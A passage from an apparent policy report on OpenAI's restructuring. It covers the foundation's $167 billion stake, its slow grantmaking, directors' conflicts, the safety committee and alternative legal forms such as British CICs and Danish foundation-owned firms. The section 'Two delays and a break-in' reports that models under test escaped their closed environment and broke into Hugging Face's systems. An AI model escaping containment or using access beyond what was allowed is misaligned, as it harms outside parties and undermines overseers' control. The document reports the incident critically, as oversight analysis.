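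Exame reports that Altman has argued it makes sense to run losses for a long time as long as the models keep improving. This could be right even for the foundation, because research can make its shares more valuable. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, up from $500 billion at the restructuring.

But OpenAI can keep this up only while someone will fund it, and each sale of new shares dilutes the existing owners. Microsoft's stake fell from about 27 per cent to about 25 per cent by June 2026. In December OpenAI was still trying to close a $20 billion funding round, and it also planned to borrow. Lenders, like suppliers, would be paid before the foundation, because OpenAI would owe them interest even in a year when it lost money.

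### Do the payments also buy control?

OpenAI and Microsoft can fairly reply that these payments buy what the mission needs. A lab needs chips and researchers to train models, and even a donor-funded lab has to pay for them before it has a surplus. Microsoft also took a risk. It recorded a net loss of $4.8 billion on its OpenAI investment in the year to June 2025. The next year it recorded a gain of $6.5 billion, mostly because the restructuring and new funding changed the value of its stake in its accounts. If OpenAI had refused to share its revenue, it might have earned much less.

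*Amoral Drift* accepts that OpenAI needed staff and computing power, but argues that the people and companies supplying them gained control as well as money. The term comes from the professors Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who used it to describe how public companies lose their social commitments. In their model, a bidder offers shareholders a high price for a clean company because it plans to make the company dirtier and more profitable. Each shareholder has too few votes to change the outcome, so they feel little responsibility for it and sell. Managers see this coming and make the company dirtier themselves to keep control. Most of the remedies Hart and Zingales suggest take power from ordinary shareholders, for example by giving it to a protected board.

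OpenAI and Anthropic both protected their boards, but the chapter argues that they guarded against the wrong people. Both gave shares to employees and to the technology companies that supply their computing power. The chapter calls these groups "superstakeholders" because they want profits, as shareholders do, but can also cripple the company by leaving. Shares give employees a reason to welcome reckless bets. Without shares, employees usually prefer a stable company, because a failed bet could put them out of work and a successful one would earn them nothing extra.

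The chapter's main evidence is Altman's firing in November 2023. Investors who had planned to buy employees' shares were pulling out and considered valuing the shares at zero. Microsoft promised jobs to all of OpenAI's staff and was central to the talks that brought Altman back. The nonprofit's board failed to keep him out even though it had no shareholders who could vote it out.

The chapter's account of what happened is openly speculative, and it overstates how much of Microsoft's power came from its shares. The shares gave Microsoft a reason to want profits, but it had leverage because OpenAI could not easily replace Microsoft's servers, and it would have had that leverage without owning any shares. OpenAI has depended less on Microsoft since April 2026, when it became free to sell all its products through any cloud. Microsoft also depends on OpenAI, which provides most of its AI revenue,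 according to The Next Web's *Microsoft’s AI business is booming*. Cutting OpenAI off would now hurt Microsoft badly, but Microsoft also has even more reason to want OpenAI's spending to grow.

The chapter is still right about the direction of the pressure, and shareholders are not its only source. A partner with a revenue share gains from every extra sale, including sales that lose the lab money. A cloud company gains when the lab uses more computing power, and employees with shares gain when investors expect higher profits. None of them earns anything directly from a delayed release or a free tool for hospitals.

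### Which safeguards fit which payments

A rule about dividends would not affect any of these payments, so each needs its own safeguard.

| Payment | Safeguard | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue share | A total cap, an end date and an exemption for sales at cost | The partner may want something else in return |
| Computing power | Several suppliers, and a right to postpone purchases if the board halts a release | Suppliers charge more for flexibility |
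| Staff shares | A yearly limit on new shares, and awards that depend on safety | Safety is hard to measure |
| Deals with insiders' companies | A public list of insiders' interests, and approval by directors with no stake | Staff may still try to please the executive |
| Reinvestment | Freedom for the nonprofit to sell shares when it needs money | The price depends on the market |

OpenAI's revenue share now has a cap and an end date, and the company can use several cloud providers. The right to postpone purchases would probably help the mission most, because without it the foundation's power to halt a release gets more expensive to use every year.

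*Amoral Drift* considers safety-linked pay, in which employees would receive more shares after about three years if the lab had met its safety goals and avoided accidents, and fewer if it had not. It proposes that an outside body judge the results, because a board that had drifted from the mission might judge its own company too generously. But some harms could take decades to appear, and few employees would wait that long for their pay.

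The chapter also discusses low-interest debt that turns into shares if the company abandons its mission. This would shrink existing shareholders' stakes, giving them a reason not to push for the change. The lab could also use the borrowed money to pay staff and suppliers in cash instead of shares. It would be difficult to find enough lenders willing to accept a low return for the sake of the mission. To cover its 2026 cash shortfall this way, OpenAI would have needed to borrow $45 billion.

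A nonprofit could also ask for a share of sales, as Microsoft has. One per cent of OpenAI's expected sales for 2026 would be $350 million, and the company would owe it even in a year without profit, when a 26 per cent share of profit would be worth nothing.

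## What has the OpenAI Foundation done with its wealth and its powers?

OpenAI Group has had no profit to share with the OpenAI Foundation, but the foundation's stake in the company has made it the richest charity in the United States. The New York Times obtained the foundation's first tax filing since the restructuring, and Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes the newspaper's report. The foundation began 2025 with about $14 million and ended it with about $167 billion, more than Harvard University or the Gates Foundation has.

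About $140.2 billion of this was shares in the company, and $26.8 billion was rights to further shares, presumably the warrant from the restructuring. If so, the foundation's package was worth about a fifth more than its shares alone. That narrows the loss critics calculated, but does not remove it if the old caps on investors' returns totalled only $275 billion. The $26.8 billion is less certain than the value of the shares, because it depends on guesses about the share price in 2040.

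The foundation's stake is probably worth more now. Not For Private Gain estimates that OpenAI's fundraising in March 2026, at a valuation of $852 billion, cut the stake from 26 per cent to 22.3 per cent, worth about $190 billion. This assumes that investors spent all $122 billion on newly issued shares. But Microsoft's stake fell only from about 27 per cent to about 25 per cent by June. If Microsoft bought none of the new shares, the foundation may still have had about 24 per cent. A reasonable middle estimate is 23 per cent, worth roughly $200 billion.

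### Grants so far

The nonprofit gave away very little before the restructuring. Its spending fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, the year OpenAI set up its company for investors, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). It granted $7.6 million in 2024 and about $41 million in 2025. Almost all of the 2025 grant money came from its People-First AI Fund, which gave $40.5 million to 208 community groups that December, according to the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*.

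In October 2025, the foundation committed $25 billion, with no deadline, to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", its term for preparing society for the problems that more capable AI brings. Taylor set out the first spending plan in March 2026 in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, saying that the foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year. The plan included research on Alzheimer's disease, open health datasets, help for workers, protection against biological threats and independent safety tests of AI models.

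By early December the foundation had approved $1 billion of grants in eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to the Chinese outlet TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*. It is therefore on course to keep its March promise, although that promise was small for a charity of this size.

| | $ billion | Share of $167 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Grants made in 2025 | 0.04 | 0.02% |
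| Grants approved in eight months of 2026 | 1 | 0.6% |
| What a 5% payout would require each year | 8.35 | 5% |
| The whole $25 billion commitment | 25 | 15% |

The 2026 figure is a fairer test of the foundation's spending than the 2025 figure, which is not a fair one because the foundation held its stake for only the last two months of that year. The foundation would take 25 years to spend $25 billion at $1 billion a year, but three years if it spent 5 per cent of its assets annually, as the law requires of private foundations.

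Not For Private Gain finds the slow pace surprising because Sam Altman said in August 2026 that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. The criticism is strong because OpenAI defended the restructuring partly by saying it would give the nonprofit money before AGI arrived.

The OpenAI Foundation's best excuse is that it had to start almost from nothing. It made its first full-time hires in March 2026, and in August it advertised more than 20 jobs and described its team as "still small". A handful of people could not choose $8 billion worth of good grants in a year, but this excuse will be much weaker by 2028.

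### Why the money is hard to spend

The shares and share rights made up nearly all of the $167 billion, so the foundation had very little cash. It also cannot count on dividends while OpenAI spends far more than it earns. To pay for large grants, the foundation has to sell shares, borrow against them or get money from someone else.

OpenAI's shares do not trade on a stock exchange, so the foundation would have to find buyers and negotiate a price. Few investors can afford purchases of the size required. To pay out 5 per cent a year, the foundation would need an annual sale larger than the $6.6 billion share sale that OpenAI's staff took part in during October 2025.

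If the foundation sold shares, it would also compete with OpenAI for investors. In December 2026 OpenAI was trying to raise $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after earlier aiming for at least $30 billion at $1.4 trillion, according to the Macedonian site Denar.mk's *„OpenAI“ очекува годинава да потроши 45 милијарди долари*. If the charity that controls OpenAI offered another $10 billion of shares at the same time, buyers might wonder what it knew, and the price could fall for everyone. The foundation probably could not get $200 billion for its stake if it sold quickly.

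There is a good argument for selling some shares anyway. Nearly all of the foundation's wealth depends on OpenAI, so it would lose about $100 billion if the company lost half its value. The argument for waiting is that OpenAI's valuation rose by 70 per cent in the five months after the restructuring, so selling early would have been expensive.

Selling shares would reduce the foundation's control less than one might expect, because it would keep its Class N stock. Suppose the foundation started with 23 per cent of the company and sold a twentieth of its remaining shares each year. After ten years it would have about 14 per cent, ignoring dilution. If every share carries one vote, removing a director against the foundation's wishes would then require 77 per cent of the other shareholders' votes, down from 87 per cent at the start. The foundation's holding would keep its value if the share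 price rose by a little over 5 per cent a year.

Borrowing would let the foundation keep its shares and votes. But it would have to pay interest in cash, and if the share price fell sharply, its lenders could demand repayment or take the shares.

### Does it pay for what the company would have bought?

In June 2026 the foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI. Not For Private Gain points out that Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft also joined and appeared to be paying from their businesses. It raises the concern that OpenAI is using charitable money for something its company could and would have paid for.

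If OpenAI Group pays $100 towards such a project, the foundation bears about $23 of the cost through its shares, and the other shareholders bear $77. If the foundation pays instead, it bears the whole $100. So if the company would otherwise have paid, the foundation has in effect given $77 to Microsoft, employees and the other investors. Outsiders can't tell whether the company would have paid, but its rivals' behaviour suggests that it might have.

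Grants can also bring the company customers. The People-First AI Fund helps local charities explore AI, and some of them will presumably end up paying for ChatGPT. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026), which announces another $50 million for 163 nonprofits, addresses this worry by calling the fund "product-agnostic" and saying that grantees may choose any tool or none. The grants are also unrestricted, so a group that decides AI is no use to it can spend the money on rent. This is a good answer for the fund, since the foundation doesn't require grantees to become customers, though some still may.

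Money could return to OpenAI more directly through a new team that the foundation was recruiting for. According to the foundation's job advertisement *Program Officer, AI Resources*, the team will obtain computing power and access to AI models for the foundation and its grantees. It will deal with suppliers across the market, but one job involves managing the relationship with OpenAI Group and "securing tokens and model access" (tokens are the units in which developers charge for using a model). If the foundation bought these from OpenAI Group at the normal price, about 77 per cent of any profit would belong to the other shareholders.

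The foundation might not need to buy model access for its grantees. The restructuring agreements with the attorneys general entitle it to free resources from the company, and it could at least try to get model access included. If it pays the company for access without first asking for it free, critics will have a much better case than they have over RAISE US.

Most of the announced programmes are easier to defend. For example, OpenAI Group seems very unlikely to pay for research into repurposing old medicines for Alzheimer's disease unless it wanted the publicity.

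### Who watches the company?

Only the foundation's directors can use its powers over the company, but in September 2026 nine of the ten directors also sat on the company's board. Two had joined in July: David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) links their appointment to a possible stock-market listing in 2027.

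Both banks are OpenAI customers. Not For Private Gain found that six of the ten directors had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a company that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models, and Adam D'Angelo runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major customer. These ties make it harder to rely on these directors to restrain the company, even if they count as independent under the agreements, which let the company's own board decide who qualifies. The ties do not prove that anyone has put business first.

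The agreements gave OpenAI a year to have two directors who sit only on the foundation's board. It already had one, Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. Not For Private Gain's September review found that OpenAI still lacked the second. On 9 September, seven weeks before the deadline, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. Christiano also joined the safety committee. He can attend the company's board meetings but cannot vote.

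Christiano is an unusually independent choice. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that there was a meaningful risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI in the very near term, and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He added that he was not endorsing OpenAI's safety practices by joining. But he and Kolter would be only two of eleven directors if nobody else has joined or left.

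The committee's members all work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no sign of dedicated staff to help them. The jobs that the foundation highlighted in August were in grantmaking, recruitment and operations. When asked about safety researchers at the *Musk v. Altman* trial, Taylor called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said that the company "ensures safety". It makes sense for the researchers to work where the models are, but a committee that depends on the company's staff for everything it knows will struggle to notice what those staff have missed or left out.

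### Two delays and a break-in

The safety committee has used its power to delay models. Kolter testified in May 2026 that it had formally requested a delay twice and had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review. He said the company had not pushed back. This is the best evidence against critics who call the foundation's control an illusion. But a delay of two days would hardly affect a company, so the evidence would be stronger if OpenAI disclosed which models the committee delayed, for how long and why.

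A more serious challenge came that summer. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that models it was testing had escaped their closed environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, on 27 June OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". The models crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed testing three days later. OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were behind the attack, and did so only after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

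The power to block a release could not have prevented the damage, because the models caused it before OpenAI released them. The committee also oversees how OpenAI develops models, so it could have asked for the tests to stop if it had known about the earlier problems. OpenAI has not said whether anyone told the committee about them. The committee is overseeing the investigation. In August, OpenAI paused some work on its next model, Astra, until it could meet stricter security rules, which was sensible but came after the break-in.

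OpenAI's written safety rules also did not yet reflect its new structure. Its Preparedness Framework, which sets out when a model is safe enough to release, dated from April 2025. As of September 2026, it still did not mention the committee's power to stop a release, although OpenAI had promised an update.

### The agreements after one year

Not For Private Gain checked OpenAI's compliance with 20 commitments in the restructuring agreements. It did not rate any of them as definitely broken.

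| Rating in September 2026 | Commitments | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | Foundation keeps its Class N stock; committee can halt releases |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | Regular meetings with the attorneys general; training on directors' duties |
| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers |
| Uncertain | 1 | Committees of independent directors |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Considering only the mission in safety decisions; free resources for the foundation |
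| Not yet due | 2 | Second foundation-only director; public report on the mission |

"Presumed compliant" mostly means that there is no public evidence either way. For eight of the commitments, the public cannot tell whether OpenAI is complying, though the attorneys general may know more.

Christiano's appointment meets one of the two commitments that were not yet due. The other is the company's annual report on its progress towards the mission. If the year runs from the restructuring, the first report was due in late October 2026. The ten latest posts on the OpenAI Foundation's news page in early November did not include it, though the company might publish it elsewhere. The posts also included no announcement of an executive director, a role the foundation had been trying to fill since March.

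Not For Private Gain calls for the report to explain what OpenAI counts as a safety decision, what the committee knew before the break-in and how directors handle conflicts between their two boards. Christiano wrote that the world should judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results", and a detailed report would make that easier.

### Does the stake make it favour profits?

If a delayed release lowered OpenAI's share price by 1 per cent, the foundation's shares would lose about $2 billion in value, twice what it planned to give away in its first year of large grants. Nonprofit advocates worry that this stake will make the foundation too lenient with the company. OpenAI says, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, that keeping both shares and control lets the foundation's giving grow with the company's commercial success. That is a good reason for a charity to own shares,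 but it doesn't resolve the worry, because the foundation still gains when the company makes more money.

The foundation already has far more money than it can spend. Losing $2 billion would not have stopped a single grant in 2026, so it can afford to be cautious about safety. Its directors can't keep the foundation's money, and the agreements require them to ignore shareholders' financial interests on safety and security. The two formal delays fit this more optimistic view of its incentives.

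The foundation's stake in OpenAI could do more harm in ordinary business decisions, where the mission does not automatically come first. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told WTOP News that whether OpenAI's product serves humanity matters as much as whether its wealth goes to charity. The directors' business ties are probably a bigger problem than the foundation's wealth, because a director whose company depends on OpenAI stands to lose personally.

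### What a listing could change

OpenAI filed confidentially in June 2026 to sell shares to the public, and Inside Philanthropy notes that charities rarely steer a company through this process. OpenAI's finance chief has told employees that the company will be public in 2027 or sooner.

Listing OpenAI's shares on a stock market would make it much easier for the foundation to spend its wealth. The foundation could regularly sell small numbers of shares at a public price, though large shareholders usually can't sell for some months after a listing. It could also spread its money across other investments, which would give it less reason to favour OpenAI's profits. Once it could sell, the foundation would find it hard to blame a low payout on a lack of buyers.

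OpenAI would also have to publish much more. Anthropic explained in its public filing who controls its board and which shares carry votes. OpenAI could describe the foundation's rights, the company's dealings with its directors and perhaps the terms of the warrant in a similar document. Investors who bought shares after reading it would have little reason to complain later that a charity had the power to halt a release.

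But a daily share price would immediately show what each halt cost, and thousands of new shareholders would complain to directors about it. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the safety committee's contractual rights will survive the listing. The company would need the foundation's consent to weaken the Class N rights, but most of the people who would give it also sit on the company's board.

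### A stake for the government

In July 2026 the press reported that OpenAI had proposed giving the US government a 5 per cent stake in the company. Under the proposal, other AI companies would do the same. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI has not said whether its 5 per cent would come from new shares or existing ones, which could include the foundation's.

At OpenAI's March valuation, 5 per cent of the company is worth about $43 billion. If OpenAI issued new shares to make up that 5 per cent, every existing owner's stake would shrink by a twentieth. The foundation's would fall from 23 per cent to just under 22 per cent, a loss of about $10 billion. If all the shares came from the foundation, its stake would fall to 18 per cent and it would lose $43 billion, while Microsoft and the other investors would lose nothing.

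The second version would be hard to reconcile with the foundation's promise to California to hold its charitable assets for the benefit of the state's residents. The foundation's board would also have to approve the gift, and nearly all of its members would be using a charity's money to protect the shareholders of a company they also direct.

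## Which other legal forms limit what owners can take out?

OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general protect its foundation's control, but they do not limit what the company may pay its other shareholders. In some countries, a company can choose a legal form that limits these payments. The forms differ in who controls the company, what investors may receive, what happens to the assets if the company is sold or closes, and who enforces the rules.

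To compare these legal forms, imagine a lab that has taken in $50 billion from outside investors and made up all its past losses. This year it has $10 billion of distributable profit, meaning profit that company law would let it pay out.

### Why the public benefit corporation is not one of these forms

OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations. If the hypothetical lab were one too, it could pay its investors the whole $10 billion. Its directors would have to weigh the public benefit first, but the law doesn't cap the dividend.

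A benefit corporation's shareholders elect its board unless the company's documents give that power to someone else, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's do. If the shareholders sell the company, they keep the proceeds. They can also vote to turn it into an ordinary company, which has required only a simple majority in Delaware since 2020. Elon Musk's xAI gave up its benefit-corporation status in 2024, and the press found out more than a year later.

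Public benefit status mainly protects directors from shareholders who might sue them for putting safety ahead of profit. Weiss thinks labs worry too much about such lawsuits. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company can already spend money on safety if they can plausibly argue that it will make the company more valuable in the long run, and courts rarely second-guess them. Silicon Valley investors also avoid suing startups because it would damage their own reputations. Public benefit status probably helps most with spending that will never pay off, which directors of an ordinary company would find harder to defend. But it permits this spending without requiring it, and any money the directors don't spend still belongs to the shareholders.

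### Britain's community interest company

A community interest company (CIC) is a British limited company that must benefit a community, which can be as large as a whole population. Shareholders control it as they would an ordinary company, so an investor who held most of a lab's shares could choose its directors.

According to the British government's *Community Interest Companies Guidance*, a CIC may pay private shareholders no more than 35 per cent of its profits and must reinvest the rest or use it for the community. The invented lab could therefore pay its investors up to $3.5 billion. *The Community Interest Company Regulations 2005* apply the limit to distributable profits, so a lab with years of losses would have to make them up before it paid anyone.

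Unlike OpenAI's old caps, this limit protects 65 per cent of each year's profit, starting in the first profitable year, but investors can collect the other 35 per cent forever. If the invented lab made a profit of $10 billion a year for 20 years, its investors could receive $70 billion.

A CIC can also pay investors interest on loans, with no special limit on normal commercial interest. If the interest depends on the company's performance, it is limited to 20 per cent a year of the average amount outstanding. This limit is generous for a company that needs a lot of money. Suppose the lab had $10 billion before paying such interest, and had raised $20 billion of its funding through performance-linked loans. It could pay the lenders $4 billion and its shareholders 35 per cent of the remaining $6 billion, for a total of $6.1 billion. If it had raised all $50 billion through these loans, the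 lenders could take the entire $10 billion.

The rules on sale and closure are stricter. A CIC can never become an ordinary company. It may sell a model or a data centre at full market value, but it has to keep the proceeds for its purpose. It may give assets away only for the benefit of the community or to another body with an asset lock, such as a charity. If it closes, the shareholders get any unpaid dividends and what they paid for their shares, and the rest goes to another asset-locked body. A technology company could buy the lab's shares and take over its board, but it could still take at most 35 per cent of the profits.

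A public official, the CIC Regulator, enforces these rules and can investigate a company or order it to hand over its property for safekeeping. In practice, the regulator does very little enforcement. The Regulator of Community Interest Companies' *Annual Report 2024 to 2025* (2025) records 37,081 companies, 36 complaints, none of them about a transfer of assets, and no formal investigations. The office spent £380,212, which is about £10 per company and roughly what OpenAI spent every eight minutes in 2025.

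The CIC Regulator may receive few complaints because CICs behave well or because, as Preston (2026) suspects in *We need pumped up CICs regulation, not a watered-down watchdog*, most people have never heard of it. The Fundraising Regulator, a separate body, received 73 complaints about CICs in the year to August 2025, more than twice as many as the CIC Regulator. The current CIC Regulator, Andy King, also runs Companies House, the register of more than five million British businesses, and has nine colleagues to help with CICs. The government plans to merge the two offices. A staff of this size could check a community café's accounts, but it would struggle to judge whether a frontier lab had overpaid a cloud company that was also one of its shareholders.

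Under the guidance, a company fails the community interest test if it carries on certain political activities. This is another problem for an AI developer, because frontier labs spend heavily on influencing legislation. A lab would need to agree with the regulator on how much of this it could do.

### Benefit societies and cooperatives

A community benefit society is an older British form that local people often use to buy a pub or a shop. Its members have one vote each, however much they have invested. They may receive interest on their shares, but only at the rate the society has to pay to attract the money, and they cannot sell the shares back for more than they paid. If that rate were 5 per cent, the invented lab's investors would receive $2.5 billion a year on their $50 billion and have no claim on any remaining surplus.

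A community benefit society can adopt a statutory asset lock, which keeps its assets committed to the community if it closes and stops members from voting to turn it into an ordinary company. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's financial regulator, registers these societies and can cancel their registration. The FCA's *Registration Function under the Co-operative and Community Benefit Societies Act 2014 Guide* (2024) allows a community interest company (CIC) to convert into a society with this lock. A CIC's investors would gain nothing from converting, because they would exchange a share of profits for interest.

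Benefit societies usually raise money by issuing shares that members can withdraw, and each person may hold at most £100,000 of them. A lab raising $50 billion this way would need more than 350,000 people to invest the maximum. Any of them could then ask for their money back, although a society can suspend withdrawals.

A cooperative serves its members, who may be workers or customers, and usually gives each of them one vote. Some cooperatives let members divide the savings if they close. If 200 researchers owned a lab of this kind with $10 billion in savings, they would each receive $50 million by closing it. An indivisible reserve removes this incentive because members may never divide it among themselves, even if the cooperative closes.

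Italy has one of the best-developed systems for limiting what the owners of cooperatives can take out. Cooperatives that want the full tax advantages must make their reserves indivisible and limit dividends to a rate slightly above the return on post-office savings bonds. When such a cooperative closes, its remaining assets go to a fund that supports other cooperatives. The government and the cooperative federations regularly inspect cooperatives. Outside investors may join but can hold at most a third of the votes. If the permitted dividend were 5 per cent, the invented lab could again pay its outside investors $2.5 billion.

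However, the reserve locks up only what the cooperative has saved. Members can still receive payments in proportion to the work they did or the goods they bought that year. In a lab owned by its researchers, the researchers would both decide on these payments and receive them, so an indivisible reserve limits investors much more tightly than it limits staff.

### Purpose trusts

A perpetual purpose trust holds property for a purpose instead of for particular people. In 2022 Yvon Chouinard, who founded the clothing company Patagonia, and his family gave such a trust all of the company's voting shares, which made up 2 per cent of the total. They gave the other 98 per cent, which were nonvoting shares, to the Holdfast Collective, an environmental nonprofit. Patagonia reinvests the profit it needs and pays Holdfast the rest, which the company expected to be about $100 million a year.

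A purpose trust does not by itself limit dividends. Patagonia has no outside investors because the family gave Holdfast the shares, so a lab with the same owners would pay investors nothing. If the invented lab gave a trust the same 2 per cent but sold the other 98 per cent to investors, it could pay them $9.8 billion.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust works in much this way, with votes but no right to any of the profit.

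A purpose trust's documents determine whether the trustees may sell the company and where the trust's share of the sale price would go. The trustees enforce the purpose themselves, and the documents usually name someone who can take them to court. No public authority routinely checks on them, because the trust is not a charity. The choice of trustees therefore matters even more than the choice of directors at a charity, where an attorney general can step in.

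### Foundation-owned companies

Foundations control some of Denmark's largest companies. These foundations have no owners or members. Each board follows a founding charter, which typically requires it to look after the company and spend the foundation's income on good causes. The Carlsberg Foundation, founded in 1876, funds scientific research with its income from the brewer, and the Novo Nordisk Foundation does the same with its income from the drug maker.

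Both companies also have thousands of ordinary shareholders. The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns about 28 per cent of Novo Nordisk's shares but has more than three-quarters of the votes, because some of its shares carry ten times as many votes as those other investors can buy. Dividends are not capped, but every share receives the same amount. With the same ownership split, the invented lab would pay $7.2 billion to outside investors and $2.8 billion to the foundation.

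A foundation could keep control with much less. If it owns a fraction *a* of the company, all in ten-vote shares, and everyone else has one-vote shares, its part of the votes is:

10*a* ÷ (1 + 9*a*)

This exceeds one half when *a* is above one-eleventh (about 9.1 per cent). The lab could therefore pay outside investors almost $9.1 billion without the foundation losing its majority.

If the company closes or someone buys it, the other shareholders keep their share of the proceeds, and the foundation must use its share for the purposes in its charter. The charter may also forbid the foundation from giving up control of the company. The Danish Business Authority supervises these foundations, and a board needs official permission to change the charter's main terms.

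OpenAI is now closer to this model than to any other in this section. Its foundation appoints the board through its special stock but has only roughly 23 per cent of the shares, so outside shareholders would receive about $7.7 billion of a $10 billion dividend. Danish law gives a public authority continuing supervision of the foundation's charter, whereas OpenAI's foundation answers to attorneys general, who have many other charities to watch.

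A foundation that controls a company will not necessarily restrain the company's pursuit of profit. In late 2025, after Novo Nordisk's share price had fallen steeply, its foundation replaced much of the company's board and installed its own chair on it, because it wanted the company to respond faster to competition. This shows that a foundation's votes can give it real power, but an ordinary large shareholder might have done the same for the same reason.

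### Do foundation-owned companies do better?

Hansmann's theory of ownership predicts that these companies should do badly, because the people who control them cannot keep the profits. Steen Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School, has spent much of his career testing this. In a 2004 study of companies on the Copenhagen stock exchange, he and Caspar Rose found that those owned by foundations performed at least as well as the others.

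*Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen, Børsting and Kuhn, 2018) compared Danish companies owned by foundations with those that had other kinds of owner. The foundations kept their shares for longer, and their companies changed managers less often, relied less on debt and survived longer. A motion by Green members of the German parliament, *Neue Rechtsform „Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen“ praxistauglich gestalten und zügig einführen* (Beck, Tesfaiesus and colleagues, 2026), cites this research as evidence that such companies can be successful, innovative and resilient in a crisis.

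The research is good evidence that a large company can do well without an owner who gets rich from it. It is weaker evidence that foundation ownership makes companies succeed, because founders choose which companies to give away. Suppose 80 per cent of strong companies last 40 years but only 20 per cent of weak ones do. If founders gave foundations all the strong companies and none of the weak ones, foundation-owned companies would be four times as likely to last 40 years as the rest, even if the foundations contributed nothing.

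Survival is also a doubtful measure of success here. A company can disappear from the records because a rival bought it at a high price, which its owners may consider a success. Foundations rarely sell their companies, and some are not allowed to, so those companies would stay in the records longer even if they were no better run.

The findings are also limited evidence about frontier labs. Low debt and patient owners suit a brewer that pays for its growth out of profits, but a frontier lab has to raise huge sums before it makes a profit. None of these measures shows whether a company served its founder's purpose, and a foundation-owned lab could be profitable and stable but still careless about safety.

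*The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2021) found that Danish companies performed better when the foundations that owned them kept some distance, for example by having different people on the two boards. The finding is only a correlation, and it concerns financial performance, but it suggests that separate boards need not make a company less successful. This weakens one possible defence of OpenAI's arrangement, in which nearly all the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board.

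### Germany's proposed company with locked assets

Germany may soon have a stricter form, the *Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen* (GmgV). Deloitte Legal's *The company with asset lock (Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen)* traces the idea to an academic draft from 2020. Supporters of the form mainly want to help medium-sized business owners who have no heir to take over. Some German companies already lock up their assets through foundations, but this is expensive, and taz's *Neue Unternehmensform* reports that shareholders may be able to vote the lock away later.

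Germany's governing parties promised the new form, the Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen (GmgV), in their coalition agreement. The justice and finance ministries set out how it might work in *Rahmenkonzept für eine Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen* (2026). Under their proposal, the company could never pay out its profits or assets, and its members could never remove this rule or convert the company into a German form without it. A member who left would get back no more than they had put in. If the company closed, anything left after paying its creditors and former members would go to another GmgV or to the state.

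Members would control the company, normally with one vote each, although a founder who brought in a business could have extra votes or a veto. Nobody could sell or inherit a membership, so an investor could not buy control. One of the associations that already audit Germany's cooperatives would check the company's books every one or two years, depending on the company's size. Unlike the CIC Regulator, it would do this without waiting for a complaint.

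The ministries also want to ban payments that rise with profits, including managers' bonuses and loan interest that depends on the company's results. They argue that the lock has to be absolute, because otherwise decisions would still depend on who stood to gain from them. Under this plan the invented lab's investors would receive nothing from the $10 billion. They could lend the lab money at ordinary interest rates, and the lab would pay that interest before calculating its profit.

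Beck and colleagues support the new form but oppose the ban. They say that startups and growing companies need profit-linked finance, and that the lock is safe as long as the investors who provide it have no votes. The ministries have the better argument about the money, because a lender with no votes could still have a contract for 90 per cent of the profits, leaving very little to lock up. But Beck and colleagues are probably right that few young companies could grow on ordinary loans. A ceiling on profit-linked interest, like the one for CICs but lower, would partly address both concerns.

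The plan's more basic weakness for protecting a mission is that it ties the assets to a company that could have any purpose. A GmgV that made AI models could reinvest its whole $10 billion in a more addictive chatbot. The ministries have raised the possibility of requiring a sustainable or public-interest purpose, and of letting founders permanently fix the company's line of business. The Greens want no restriction on purpose, because the form is meant to help businesses of every kind find successors.

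Business groups and lawyers dislike the proposal for other reasons. The chambers of commerce (DIHK) argue in *Rahmenkonzept des Bundesministeriums der Justiz und für Verbraucherschutz* (2026) that it would strengthen neither growth nor competitiveness. The German bar association (Deutscher Anwaltverein) warns in *Bedenken und Forderungen zum Rahmenkonzept zur Einführung einer Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen* (2026) that it would make financing harder and could keep a company from the owner best able to run it. Supporters point to a 2021 survey of 417 medium-sized family businesses, in which 72 per cent favoured a new legal form and 42 per cent could imagine using it. The survey came five years before the ministries published their terms, so it does not show that these businesses would accept a ban on profit-linked finance.

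No company can use the form yet. When the two ministers presented their plan in March 2026, the rest of the government had not agreed to it, according to dpa-AFX's *SPD-Minister schlagen neue Form von Unternehmen vor*. In July the Greens were urging the government to produce a bill. In November a business consultant's press release, *Neue Rechtsform für Unternehmensnachfolge* (2026), still described the GmgV as a plan.

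Germany is also changing its law on cooperatives through a separate bill, which parliament first debated on 14 October. In *Neues Genossenschaftsgesetz*, written for a network of housing cooperative members in Berlin, Piening (2026) fears that the bill will give investors more room. The ministries' plan for the GmgV would also let existing cooperatives write an asset lock into their rules.

### What investors could receive under each form

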